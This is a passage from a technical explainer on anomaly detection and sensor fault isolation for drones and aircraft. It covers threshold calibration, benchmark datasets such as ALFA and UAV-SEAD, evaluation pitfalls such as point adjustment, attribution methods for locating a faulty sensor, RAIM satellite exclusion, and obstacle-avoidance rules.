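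The chi-square threshold is too low when two channels carry the same signal. For two independent sensors, a threshold of 18.5 gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But identical channels always have the same p-value, so the sum exceeds 18.5 whenever that p-value is below about 1%, and false alarms are about ten times as frequent as intended. Alnegheimish and colleagues instead fit a Gamma distribution, a more flexible curve, to the mean and variance of the sums in the training data. In this example, the fit is exact and gives the correct threshold, 27.6.

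Another option is to set the threshold at the highest score in a record of normal flight, as Khalastchi and colleagues did with their sliding window. A longer record gives fewer false alarms. With 100,000 independent scores instead of a window of 100, a false alarm occurs about once every 2.8 hours at ten samples a second. However, one glitch in the record can raise the threshold for every later flight.

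Setting the threshold at a quantile makes it less sensitive to a single glitch. Engineers can run the finished detector on normal flights that were not in its training data, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that 5% of those flights exceed. They need separate flights because a detector usually gives lower scores to its own training data. Wang and colleagues set TGTV's threshold on validation flights with a related method, peaks over threshold, which fits a curve to the highest scores and extrapolates to rarer ones.

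### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* chooses the quantile so that the false alarm rate has a guaranteed upper limit. Given one score from each of *n* normal flights and a target rate α, it sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 200 flights and a target of 5%, *k* is 191, so nine flights score above the threshold. A new normal flight is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and ten of those places are above the threshold. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 10/201, just under 5%. A target of 0.1% would require at least 999 flights, and with exactly 999 the threshold would be the highest score.

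The 5% limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the sets of 200 flights that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the real rate will usually be between 2% and 8%. The calibration uses only normal flights, so it guarantees nothing about missed faults.

The calculation assumes that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 201 scores is equally probable. Consecutive readings break this assumption because a gust that raises one score usually raises the next few as well, producing runs of high scores that would disappear if the scores were shuffled. A 20-minute flight produces 12,000 scores at ten samples a second, but it samples only one day's wind and one payload. If engineers calibrate on a flight from a calm day, the detector may raise alarms for minutes at a time on the first windy day.

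Using one score per flight avoids this problem, but flights may not be exchangeable either, because motors wear and an operator may expand into a windier region. Hodge and colleagues warn that developers often assume operational data will follow the same distribution as the training and test data, which is unrealistic in open environments. A threshold that adapts during flight could follow such changes, but it could also adapt to a slow fault, as a sliding window does. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists dynamic thresholds among the field's open problems.

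### Requiring several alarms in a row

A system can ignore isolated false detections by raising an alarm only after several consecutive samples exceed the threshold. If a detector falsely flags 0.1% of samples and these errors are independent, then at ten samples a second, three in a row occur about once every 28,000 hours.

Real errors tend to come in runs, which makes requiring three flagged samples in a row much less effective. Suppose the detector still flags 0.1% of normal samples, but each flagged sample has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The rule then leaves about five false alarms an hour.

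The rule also delays real alarms. Waiting for three samples adds at least 0.2 seconds at ten samples a second, and at least one second for a detector like TGTV that produces a score every half second. The delay grows if the fault does not push every sample over the threshold. If each faulty sample has an independent 50% chance of being flagged, then at ten samples a second the average wait is two samples (0.2 seconds) for the first flag and 14 samples (1.4 seconds) for three in a row. Requiring three of the last five samples shortens the wait, because one missed sample does not restart the count.

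### ALFA: sudden faults on one aircraft

In *ALFA*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) published recordings of 47 autonomous flights by a two-metre propeller aircraft. They cut the engine in 23 flights, jammed one or more control surfaces in 14, and caused no fault in the other ten. The autopilot software triggered each fault on command from the ground, so the type and time of nearly every fault are known. But the fault label can appear up to 0.2 seconds late, about as long as their detector took to detect a stuck rudder.

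ALFA is useful for testing how quickly a detector reacts to a sudden loss of the engine or a control surface. It contains no sensor faults or gradual faults, and the researchers left out many faults that could have destroyed the aircraft. Recordings of engine failures continue for only 16 seconds on average after the fault, so slower detectors have little time to respond.

The dataset is also too small to measure a low false alarm rate. It has 66 minutes of normal flight, including the time before each fault. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could be as high as 2.7 an hour, at 95% confidence.

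Faults are also far more common in ALFA than in everyday operation. If the detector in the fleet example flagged 95% of ALFA's faulty flights and 5% of its normal ones, 99% of the flagged flights would be faulty, compared with 3.7% in the fleet.

### UAV-SEAD: natural anomalies, mostly indoors

UAV-SEAD, by Kabaoglu and Sariel, contains 1,396 real flights totaling more than 52 hours. The researchers flew six quadcopter configurations and injected no faults. Experts found nothing abnormal in 900 of the flights, which total 38 hours. If a detector raised no false alarms in those flights, its true rate would be at most about one every 13 hours, at 95% confidence.

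In the other flights, the experts labelled two and a half hours as anomalous and divided them into four classes. The last column of the table gives the average precision that Wei and colleagues report for AeroTSBoost on flights not used in training.

| Class | Flights | Anomalous time | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| External position (from cameras, lidar or radio beacons) | 197 | 77 min | 0.66 |
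| Global position (from GPS) | 41 | 36 min | 0.26 |
| Altitude | 78 | 26 min | 0.10 |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 min | 0.41 |

Another 141 flights looked abnormal but did not clearly fit any class. The external position class makes up half of the labelled time, so a detector can score well overall and still miss most altitude anomalies, the class that would include a frozen altimeter. Mechanical and electrical anomalies were rarer in the test but had higher scores, so rarity does not explain the low score for altitude anomalies. The GPS result is uncertain because it varied widely between repetitions.

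UAV-SEAD can be used to test whether a detector finds unplanned anomalies, but not to measure detection delay precisely, because Kabaoglu and Sariel intend its labels to mark the general period of an anomaly rather than its exact start and end. The true cause of an anomaly is often uncertain, which makes the dataset less useful for testing isolation. Only four and a half hours of the recordings include GPS data, so the dataset provides weak evidence about outdoor delivery flights.

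### Training and testing on the same flight

Many detectors score overlapping windows of data. Wei and colleagues use windows of 96 samples, each starting eight samples after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 88 samples. If researchers randomly split such windows between training and testing, most test windows have a near copy in the training set. This is a form of *data leakage*, in which a detector learns from information it would not have in operation. The detector can then perform well on the test by memorising individual flights.

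He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FG-DeformT*, measured the effect on ALFA by testing the same detectors with random windows and then with whole flights held out:

| Detector | F1, random windows | F1, whole flights held out |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.978 | 0.616 |
| Transformer | 0.989 | 0.623 |
| PatchTST (Transformer variant) | close to or above 0.98 | 0.311 |
| FG-DeformT | 1.000 | 0.933 |

FG-DeformT, the researchers' own detector, is a Transformer that can shift signals in time to line them up. Its F1 score of 0.933 is only slightly better than that of a detector that flags every window, which would score about 0.90 because 83% of the windows in this test were anomalous. The LSTM and the ordinary Transformer scored well below that. In a separate set of runs, FG-DeformT scored 0.935 with the time shifts turned off. That version is close to an ordinary Transformer, so differences in training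 may explain much of FG-DeformT's lead.

Wei and colleagues found a smaller drop on UAV-SEAD. AeroTSBoost's average precision was 0.752 without a gap between the training and test parts of each flight, and 0.607 with one. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The gap also removed about two thirds of the anomalous test windows, and the average precision of the isolation forest, which is trained without labels, fell by a larger proportion, from 0.248 to 0.158.

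A detector for future flights needs to be tested on whole flights that were held out from its development. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of motion models for very small drones, notes that randomly splitting windows between training and test sets can be suitable for estimating values within a known recording.

Data preparation can also leak information. Wei and colleagues fill in missing readings using both earlier and later values, which works for reviewing logs after landing. They say live use would require a different method, because the later values are not yet available during a flight.

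### Choosing the threshold on the test data

According to *DQE* (2026), a paper on evaluation measures, researchers commonly choose the threshold that gives each detector its best result on each test recording. An operator cannot do this, because it requires knowing where the faults are. The false alarm rate of 0.0013 in Khalastchi and colleagues' flight-simulator tests came from a threshold chosen this way. Wei and colleagues also report F1 scores with thresholds chosen on the test labels, but they call those scores upper limits and rely mainly on average precision, which needs no threshold.

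A threshold can depend on the test data even if it is set without the labels. *RATFM* (2025), which adapts a general forecasting model to anomaly detection, sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of the test scores. The detector therefore needs the complete recording before it can raise an alarm, and faults in the recording increase the threshold.

A fault that fills a tenth of the recording can raise the threshold above its own scores and go undetected. Similarly, a stuck sensor can go undetected when its faulty readings are in the training data. In ALFA, about 16% of the recorded time comes after a fault.

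### Point adjustment

Many studies of anomaly detection apply *point adjustment* before calculating the F1 score. If the detector flags at least one sample during a fault, every sample of that fault counts as detected, on the reasoning that one alarm may be enough for a timely response. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which this raises a detector's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing any of its alarms.

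Point adjustment rewards random alarms because a long fault is likely to contain at least one. The average engine-failure flight in ALFA has 99 seconds before the fault and 16 seconds after it starts, or 990 normal and 160 faulty samples at ten a second. Suppose a detector flags 2% of samples at random. The probability that it flags at least one faulty sample is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or 96%. If it does, point adjustment counts all 160 as detected. Over many such flights, 96% of the faulty samples therefore count as detected, while the detector flags only about 20 normal samples per flight. Its F1 score is 0.92 with point adjustment and 0.03 without it.

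Siwon Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem on standard benchmarks in 2022. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), their results showed that random scores beat the leading detectors on most of the datasets with point adjustment but did worst without it. Lyu reproduced the effect on synthetic data in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), with random scores reaching an F1 of 0.891.

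### Measures that resist random alarms

Several newer measures give less credit for a lucky hit. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) reviews many of them, including the last three in the table below. The scores are for the same random detector on the same average ALFA flight.

| Measure | When a fault counts as detected | F1 of random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Point by point | Each sample counts separately | 0.03 |
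| Point adjustment | One hit credits the whole fault | 0.92 |
| Delay limit | One hit within the first second credits the whole fault | 0.28 |
| Minimum coverage | Flags on at least 20% of the fault credit all of it | 0.03 |
| Composite F-score | One hit counts as one detected fault; precision counts single samples | 0.24 |

*Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the composite score when one warning at any time during the anomaly is enough. For a drone that has lost its engine, a limit on detection delay is more useful, because an alarm 15 seconds later may come after the crash.

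Lyu tested 11 replacements for ordinary point adjustment on six public benchmarks, none of which consists of drone flights. The main benchmark contains 250 recordings, each with a single anomaly. For each recording, Lyu checked whether random scores could reach 90% of the best result from six real detectors. Under every measure, one random attempt reached that level on at most 11% of the recordings.

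The results changed when Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, as researchers do when they train a network repeatedly and report only the best run. Under affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close in time to an anomaly, the best of three attempts reached the 90% mark on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 reached it on 98%. Under measures based on the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, the best of 41 reached it on 60% to 64% of the recordings, compared with 8% under average precision.

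Average precision is harder to inflate on these recordings because anomalies typically made up only 0.34% of the samples, so random scores have low average precision. It is easier to inflate on ALFA, where anomalies are more common. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating how many runs the researchers tried.

Many measures also don't reflect how false alarms are spread over time. *DQE* compares two detectors whose false alarms have the same total duration, but one raises several separate alarms, so it would trigger more unnecessary interventions. Most of the measures it examines score the two equally. If each false alarm makes a drone land, an operator needs to know the number of separate false alarms per hour.

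For detectors that run during flight, Keipour and colleagues recommend reporting the longest detection time as well as the average, because one long delay can mean losing the aircraft. They also score whole flights instead of individual samples, so a flight with any false alarm counts as a false detection.

The choice of measure can change which detector ranks first. Wei and colleagues compared their detector, AeroTSBoost, with a random forest on ALFA flights not used in training. AeroTSBoost had the higher average precision when they ranked windows, 0.926 against 0.884. When they instead counted separate alarms and faults, the random forest had the higher F1 score, 0.841 against 0.769.

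## Finding the sensor responsible

A high Mahalanobis distance shows that a set of readings does not fit together, but not which sensor is at fault. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) point out in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* that the formula adds up a term for every pair of sensors and returns a single number. When the two altimeters read +1.5 and −1.5 standard deviations, leaving out either one lowers the squared distance *D*² from 45 to 2.25, so the drop does not show which one is faulty.

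### Adding a third altimeter

Suppose the drone has three altimeters, A, B and C, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A and C read +1.5 and B reads −1.5. *D*² is now 60.3, far above the 99.9% threshold of 16.3 for three sensors. Leaving out one altimeter at a time gives these results:

| Altimeter left out | *D*² of the other two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45.0 | 15.3 |
| B | 2.37 | 57.9 |
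| C | 45.0 | 15.3 |

Only leaving out B brings the score below the two-sensor threshold of 13.8, so B is probably the faulty one.

A detector can get these reductions without recalculating the distance each time. Leaving out sensor *i* lowers *D*² by

[(**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**))ᵢ]² / (**Σ**⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The numerator is the square of the *i*-th entry of the product of the inverse covariance matrix and the deviation vector. The denominator is the *i*-th diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix, which in this example has 6.79 on the diagonal and −3.21 everywhere else. B's entry in the product is 6.79 × (−1.5) − 3.21 × (1.5 + 1.5) = −19.82, so its ratio is 19.82²/6.79 = 57.9.

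The formula gives the same result as predicting each sensor from the others and squaring the residual's z-score. When A and C both read +1.5, the best prediction for B is +1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.384. B reads 2.92 lower, which is 7.61 standard deviations, and squaring that gives 57.9.

### Four ways to rank the sensors

The simplest method picks the sensor with the largest z-score. It fails here because all three altimeters are 1.5 standard deviations from their means.

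A *contribution plot* splits the anomaly score into one squared term per sensor and identifies the sensor with the largest term. For *D*², the terms come from multiplying the deviation by the square root of the inverse covariance matrix and squaring each entry of the result.

*Shapley attribution* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Applied to sensors, it sets every reading to its normal mean, restores the real readings one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the score. A sensor's contribution is the average change it causes over every possible order of restoring the readings. This normally takes a lot of computing, but Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved that for *D*² the average equals (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)(**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**))ᵢ.

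*Reconstruction-based contribution* replaces one sensor's reading with the value that lowers the score the most. For *D*², this lowers the score by the same amount as leaving the sensor out, so the formula above applies.

The table compares the four methods on the original example and on a second case, in which B froze at its average altitude and the drone then climbed until A and C read +2. In the second case, *D*² is 28.6, which also raises an alarm.

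| Method | A and C (each), B at −1.5 | B at −1.5 | A and C (each), B frozen at 0 | B frozen at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of z-score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution plot | 12.0 | 36.3 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Shapley attribution | 15.3 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | 15.3 | 57.9 | 7.5 | 24.4 |

With B frozen, the largest z-score and Shapley attribution both point to the two working altimeters. B's Shapley contribution is zero because the formula multiplies by the sensor's deviation from its own mean, which is zero for B. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also describe a version that compares each reading with the value expected from the other sensors, which should avoid this error. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends Shapley attribution to recordings over time, with each contribution assigned to one sensor during one interval.

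TGTV, the drone detector by Wang and colleagues, applies Shapley attribution to its neural network's output. It cuts a four-second window into six segments, replaces some of them with data from training windows, and measures how the output changes for each of the 64 combinations. It then lists the five sensors that contributed most during the important segments. Trying every combination of its 48 quantities would take about 280 trillion runs, so the sensor contributions are presumably estimated from a few random orderings.

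Three raters with experience in drone flight control and fault diagnosis gave TGTV's written diagnoses 4.67 out of 5 for supporting evidence, compared with 2.33 for a language model that did not receive the evidence. The ratings do not measure whether the top-ranked sensor was the right one, and ALFA is poorly suited to testing that because it contains no sensor faults. Wang and colleagues describe the contributions as associative clues. The contributions show which inputs the network's output depended on, and those inputs may not be the cause of the fault.

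### Smearing

A fault in one sensor can raise the contributions of others because detectors use each sensor to predict its neighbours. This effect is called *smearing*.

For example, suppose a forecasting network predicts an altimeter's next reading as 80% of its last reading plus 20% of the last GPS altitude, and predicts the next GPS altitude as the average of the two. If the altimeter consistently reads 10 metres too high, its predicted reading is 8 metres too high, so its residual is only 2 metres. The predicted GPS altitude is 5 metres too high, so the working GPS has a residual of −5 metres. A larger altimeter fault increases both residuals in proportion, so the GPS residual is still larger in magnitude.

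Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues demonstrated smearing in a network that monitored eight sensors (*A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs*, 2019). They added a growing offset to one sensor. A healthy sensor had the largest contribution until the offset reached about 15% of the faulty sensor's average reading.

They then trained a network with a penalty on the covariance between its predictions, which weakens each sensor's influence on the predictions for the others. This lowered the limit to about 5%. The penalty also makes the predictions less accurate, so they suggest using an ordinary network to detect faults and the penalised one only to identify the faulty sensor.

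Smearing also occurs without neural networks. In *Distributed Anomaly Detection and Estimation over Sensor Networks*, Doostmohammadian and Charalambous (2022) show that when each sensor's estimate uses its neighbours' measurements, a fault in one sensor also appears in its neighbours' residuals. They limit this by choosing the estimator's gains so that a neighbour's residual contains only a small fraction of the error in the faulty sensor's own residual.

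Several simultaneous faults make isolation even harder. With 20 sensors, there are more than a million possible combinations of faulty ones. Haldimann and colleagues avoid checking them all by starting with the sensor that has the largest contribution and subtracting its estimated error. If the overall residual falls and the detector is no more likely to raise an alarm, the sensor stays on the list of possibly faulty sensors. The algorithm then moves to the next sensor, so it needs at most 20 checks.

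### When reconstruction is guaranteed to find the right sensor

Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, state that reconstruction-based contribution is guaranteed not to rank a healthy sensor above the faulty one when the whole deviation from normal comes from one sensor's fault, which means that every other sensor reads exactly its normal mean.

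The reason is a property of the inverse covariance matrix. Let *ω*ᵢⱼ be its entries, and suppose sensor *i* has an error *f* and all the others are at their means. Sensor *i* then contributes *f*²*ω*ᵢᵢ, and any other sensor *j* contributes *f*²*ω*ᵢⱼ²/*ω*ⱼⱼ. Because *ω*ᵢⱼ² is never larger than *ω*ᵢᵢ*ω*ⱼⱼ in such a matrix, smearing can raise sensor *j*'s contribution but cannot make it larger than sensor *i*'s. Contribution plots don't guarantee this, even for a single fault, however large.

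Real sensors are never all at their means, so the guarantee holds only approximately, and it holds best when the fault is much larger than normal variation. The method can fail, for example, when one of two altimeters freezes. Suppose B froze at its mean of 0 and the drone climbed until A correctly reads +3. Leaving out A lowers *D*² by 47.4, while leaving out B lowers it by 38.4, so the method wrongly picks A. This happens because an altitude of +3 is rare in the record, and the formula counts a rare reading against the sensor that gives it.

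Cartocci and colleagues tested the methods on recordings of 18 measured quantities from a Tecnam P92, a light aircraft. They added constant errors to the airspeed readings from four flights, which totaled 2 hours and 21 minutes excluding take-offs and landings. The table gives the percentage of samples for which each method correctly identified the airspeed sensor. The score was a version of *D*² limited to the main patterns that PCA found in the data.

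| Airspeed error | Contribution plot | Reconstruction | Contribution plot, with the last second of data | Reconstruction, with the last second of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 | 41.8 | 3.5 | 87.1 |
| 2 m/s | 5.6 | 76.2 | 11.5 | 99.1 |
| 3 m/s | 13.6 | 90.0 | 12.6 | 99.9 |

The contribution plot was worse than chance for the smallest error, since picking one of the 18 sensors at random would be right 5.6% of the time. The researchers also ranked sensors by their share of the PCA reconstruction error. In that test, the contribution plot did better than the reconstruction ranking once, by 29.7% to 21.8%, for an error of 1 m/s without the earlier data.

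Reconstruction also estimates the size of the fault. With the last second of data included, the estimate was off by about 0.13 m/s on average for all three error sizes. An autopilot could therefore correct a constant airspeed error instead of discarding the sensor.

For smaller faults, Cartocci and colleagues added up evidence over time. At each sample, the sensor with the largest contribution gains 0.01 points and every other sensor loses 0.005, with totals kept between 0 and 1. A sensor counts as faulty when its total reaches 0.2, which takes at least two seconds at ten samples a second. A total tends to rise only if the sensor has the largest contribution in more than a third of samples, so a healthy sensor that has it only occasionally doesn't reach 0.2.

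For an airspeed error of 0.75 m/s, this filter raised the share of correct picks from about 67% to 94%. The airspeed sensor took about five seconds to stand out. All these results are for constant errors in one sensor, and they assume that a detector noticed the fault immediately.

### Naming the top sensors in Amazon warehouses

M2AD, the industrial detector by Alnegheimish and colleagues, also ranks sensors. Amazon's warehouse technicians need to know which part of a machine to inspect, so the system shows them the five sensors that contributed most to an alarm. A sensor's contribution is its share of the anomaly score, the weighted sum of −2 ln *p*. With equal weights, the sensor with the least probable forecast error comes first. This is close to picking the sensor with the largest z-score, but it uses forecast errors instead of raw readings.

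The researchers tested M2AD's ranking of measurements on public data from computer servers, where labels list the measurements responsible for each anomaly. M2AD detected 297 of the 327 anomalies. Among those detected, the top-ranked measurement was correct 81% of the time, and the top five included a correct measurement 95% of the time. The forecasts use all the measurements, so an anomaly in one can distort the forecasts for others. This smearing may explain some of the errors.

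The Amazon data has no labels for the responsible sensor, so it can only show whether the alarms were useful. It contains vibration, temperature and motor current measurements from 130 machines at two sites over ten months. Alnegheimish and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the machine was stopped for repair one to seven days later.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, existing system | 19.2% | 23.1% |
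| Correct alarms, M2AD | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| Repairs that M2AD predicted | 17.4% | 44.8% |

M2AD raised about one alarm per machine every two months. A list of five sensors that may be responsible is useful to a technician who can inspect each one. A drone in flight has to select which readings to keep using, so the 81% figure for the top-ranked sensor is more relevant to drones.

### How satellite receivers exclude a bad measurement

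Satellite navigation receivers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM) checks whether the signals from different satellites are consistent, and some versions exclude the inconsistent one.

A GPS receiver measures its distance to each satellite and calculates four unknowns: three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) explains how many satellites it needs for each task, and the numbers correspond to those for altimeters:

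| Task | Altimeters (one unknown) | Satellites (four unknowns) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the altitude or position | 1 | 4 |
| Detect one faulty measurement | 2 | 5 |
| Identify and exclude it | 3 | 6 |

A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in the check. These numbers are minimums, and a receiver may need more satellites if those in view are badly placed in the sky.

Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, divide the procedure into three steps:

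1. **Detect.** The receiver tests whether all the measurements are consistent.
2. **Test the alternatives.** If they are not, it leaves out one satellite, or one group of satellites, at a time and repeats the test on the rest.
3. **Exclude or stop.** If a remaining set passes, the receiver continues with that set. If none passes, the aircraft has to interrupt the operation, for example by abandoning a landing approach.

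One common test, *solution separation*, compares the position calculated from all the satellites with the position calculated without each one. Joerger and Pervan illustrate the geometry with one unknown and three equally accurate measurements, which is the same arrangement as three altimeters. Suppose altimeter A reads 60.2 metres, B is frozen at 40 and C reads 59.8. The average of all three is 53.3 metres. Leaving out B changes the average most, by 6.7 metres, compared with 3.4 for A and 3.2 for C. A and C differ by only 0.4 metres.

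Unlike *D*², this test does not compare readings with a normal altitude, so it treats an unusually high reading as evidence of a fault only if the other altimeters disagree with it. If A reads +3 and B is frozen at 0, the test reports a disagreement but does not identify the faulty altimeter, whereas reconstruction with *D*² wrongly identifies A, the working one, as faulty.

### The risk of excluding a good measurement

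Exclusion can remove a working sensor and keep the faulty one. With three altimeters, RAIM in effect keeps the two closest readings. If the altimeters have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an error of 3σ in one of them makes this rule discard a healthy altimeter about 22% of the time. The rate falls to 4% for an error of 5σ and 0.1% for 8σ.

In aviation, *integrity risk* is the probability of a dangerously wrong position without a warning, and *continuity risk* is the probability of an unplanned interruption. Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion reduces continuity risk but increases integrity risk, partly because of wrong exclusions. Receivers that use several satellite systems can have 25 to 35 satellites in view, so a fault in one of them is more likely, and without exclusion every detected fault would interrupt the flight.

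According to Navipedia, the probability of a GPS failure is about one in 10,000 per hour. Many aviation operations require an integrity risk below one in 10 million per hour, so a monitor can miss only about one failure in 1,000.

Receivers quantify the remaining uncertainty as a *protection level*, a limit that the position error should exceed only with a specified, very small probability. *Urban Road Safety Prediction* (2022), which applies the method to road vehicles, explains that after a receiver excludes a satellite, the protection level has to account for the probability that it excluded the wrong one. The vehicle can then continue only if the protection level is small enough for its current task.

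Combining satellite measurements with an IMU makes it harder to exclude a faulty satellite. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) describes a method that estimates position from the last 15 seconds of data. If a satellite became faulty earlier in that period, removing only its current measurement leaves part of the error in the estimate. The method does not yet include the probability of wrong exclusion in its protection levels.

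Many RAIM methods assume that only one satellite is faulty. According to Navipedia, this assumption becomes questionable as the number of visible satellites grows. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), which adapts RAIM to drones, notes that later versions of RAIM allow for several faults. These versions still need enough good measurements to compare. In simulations with eight faulty measurements, *Greedy Detection and Exclusion of Multiple Faults using Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2024) found that exclusion was less accurate at locations with fewer satellites in view.

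Excluding a sensor also reduces redundancy. A drone that drops altimeter B can still detect a disagreement between A and C, but it can't tell which is wrong. Doostmohammadian and Charalambous therefore design sensor networks that can lose a chosen number of sensors and still estimate everything they need to.

### When two sensors share a fault

Picking the altimeter that disagrees with the other two amounts to a majority vote, which works if at most one altimeter is wrong. Suppose instead that A and C get their air pressure through the same tube, and a blockage makes both read +1.5 when the drone is at −1.5. The readings are the same as in the original example, so *D*² is again 60.3 and leaving out B lowers it by 57.9, even though B is now the only correct altimeter.

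Excluding the correct altimeter also stops the alarm, because the two faulty ones agree and their score of 2.37 is normal. This is worse for the autopilot than only reporting that the altimeters disagree. Majority voting has excluded correct sensors in this way on real aircraft.

Independent double faults are much less of a problem. If each altimeter fails on one flight in 10,000, two of the three fail on the same flight about once in 33 million flights. They would usually show different wrong values, so no two altimeters would agree and RAIM's third step would stop the operation. A shared tube that becomes blocked once in 100,000 flights would cause double faults over 300 times as often as independent failures do, and the two wrong readings would match.

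A safer rule gives one vote to each independent source instead of each sensor. A and C then share one vote and B has the other, so the vote is tied, as it is with two altimeters. A fourth altimeter on the same tube would not help. GPS altitude or a downward range sensor could break the tie, because a blocked tube affects neither.

To apply this rule, engineers have to list what the sensors share, including power supplies, wiring, software and exposure to ice. Correlations from normal flights cannot replace this list, because two altimeters on the same tube can be as correlated as two on separate tubes until the shared tube is blocked.

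## Using the most anomalous sensor to choose a direction

If the sensor that caused an alarm points outwards, its bearing shows which side of the vehicle the unusual reading came from. A simple rule is for the vehicle to move opposite to the direction faced by the outward-facing sensor with the highest anomaly score.

Let sensor *i* have the z-score *z*ᵢ and point along the unit vector **u**ᵢ. The rule picks the sensor *k* with the largest |*z*ₖ| and moves the vehicle along −**u**ₖ. This direction is safe only under five conditions:

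1. The sensor works. If it has a fault, or if isolation has blamed the wrong sensor, the opposite direction means nothing.
2. The sensor measures the surroundings. An abnormal barometer or battery reading gives the vehicle nothing to move away from.
3. The autopilot knows the sensor's bearing. If it plans the escape on a map, a compass error turns the path by the same angle. An error of 30 degrees shifts the drone 1 metre sideways for every 2 metres of travel, and an error above 90 degrees sends it towards the obstacle.
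4. The deviation signals danger. Some unusual readings come from harmless or even helpful changes, such as more open space.
5. The opposite path is clear, and the vehicle can take it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot fly backwards. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 6 m/s² covers 33 metres before it can reverse.

### Four range sensors

Suppose a drone has four range sensors. In normal flight, each one's readings averaged 4.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The drone then meets an obstacle:

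| Sensor | Reading | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 2.0 m | −4.0 |
| Right | 4.3 m | +0.6 |
| Back | 3.8 m | −0.4 |
| Left | 4.1 m | +0.2 |

The front sensor has the largest deviation, so the drone moves back. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, the alarm ends when the front reading reaches 2.5 metres, after half a metre of travel. The back sensor then reads 3.3 metres, a z-score of −1.4, so the move does not trigger a new alarm. The rule works here because all five conditions hold.

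### An open door repels the drone

Suppose the right-hand sensor faces an open door and reads 7.0 metres, while the obstacle is still 2.0 metres in front. The right-hand reading has a z-score of +6 and the front reading has a z-score of −4. Because +6 is larger in magnitude, the rule moves the drone left, away from the largest free space and no further from the obstacle.

Keeping the sign of the z-score solves this. For a horizontal range sensor only short readings signal danger, so engineers can define a danger score

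*w*ᵢ = max(0, −*z*ᵢ).

The door then scores 0, the obstacle scores 4, and the drone moves back. The sign that counts as dangerous has to be set separately for each sensor. On a wheeled robot, for example, a long reading from a sensor aimed at the floor ahead can mean a staircase.

A long reading also does not prove the way is open. Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *REFLEX*, a study of drones that recover from hitting walls, that glass and other transparent obstacles are difficult to detect reliably. A beam that passes through a window measures the distance to whatever is behind it. Ignoring a long reading is therefore safer than steering the drone toward it.

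The signed score still measures how unusual a distance is, which can differ from how soon the drone will hit something. Suppose one object is 2.0 metres in front of the drone and approaching at 0.2 metres a second, while another is 3.5 metres to the left and approaching at 3.5 metres a second. The front sensor scores 4 and the left one scores 1, but the object on the left will reach the drone in one second, while the one in front will take ten. For range sensors, dividing the distance by the closing speed ranks dangers better than an anomaly score. Anomaly scores are more useful for measurements without an obvious danger limit, such as the appearance of the ground.

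### Obstacles in front and behind

If one obstacle is 2.0 metres in front of the drone and another is 1.8 metres behind it, the back sensor has the higher score, 4.4 against 4, so the drone moves forward. Once it passes the midpoint between the obstacles, the front sensor has the higher score, so the drone moves back. It can go back and forth until the battery runs out, even if the way to the left is open.

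A weighted sum over all the bearings uses every sensor at once:

**v** = −Σ *w*ᵢ**u**ᵢ.

Each sensor pushes the drone away from its own side in proportion to its danger score:

| Sensor | Reading | Danger score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 2.0 m | 4.0 | 4.0 backwards |
| Right | 3.0 m | 2.0 | 2.0 to the left |
| Back | 1.8 m | 4.4 | 4.4 forwards |
| Left | 4.2 m | 0 | none |

The pushes from front and back almost cancel, leaving a net push of 0.4 forwards and 2.0 to the left. The drone moves about 79 degrees to the left of straight ahead and leaves the gap.

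The sum gives no direction when the pushes cancel. Without the obstacle on the right, the drone settles midway between the other two, where both pushes are 4.2, and hovers there although both sides are open. The same problem affects artificial potential fields, an older navigation method in which obstacles repel a robot and its target attracts it. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar note in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) that such methods can get stuck at points like this one and often oscillate with few sensors.

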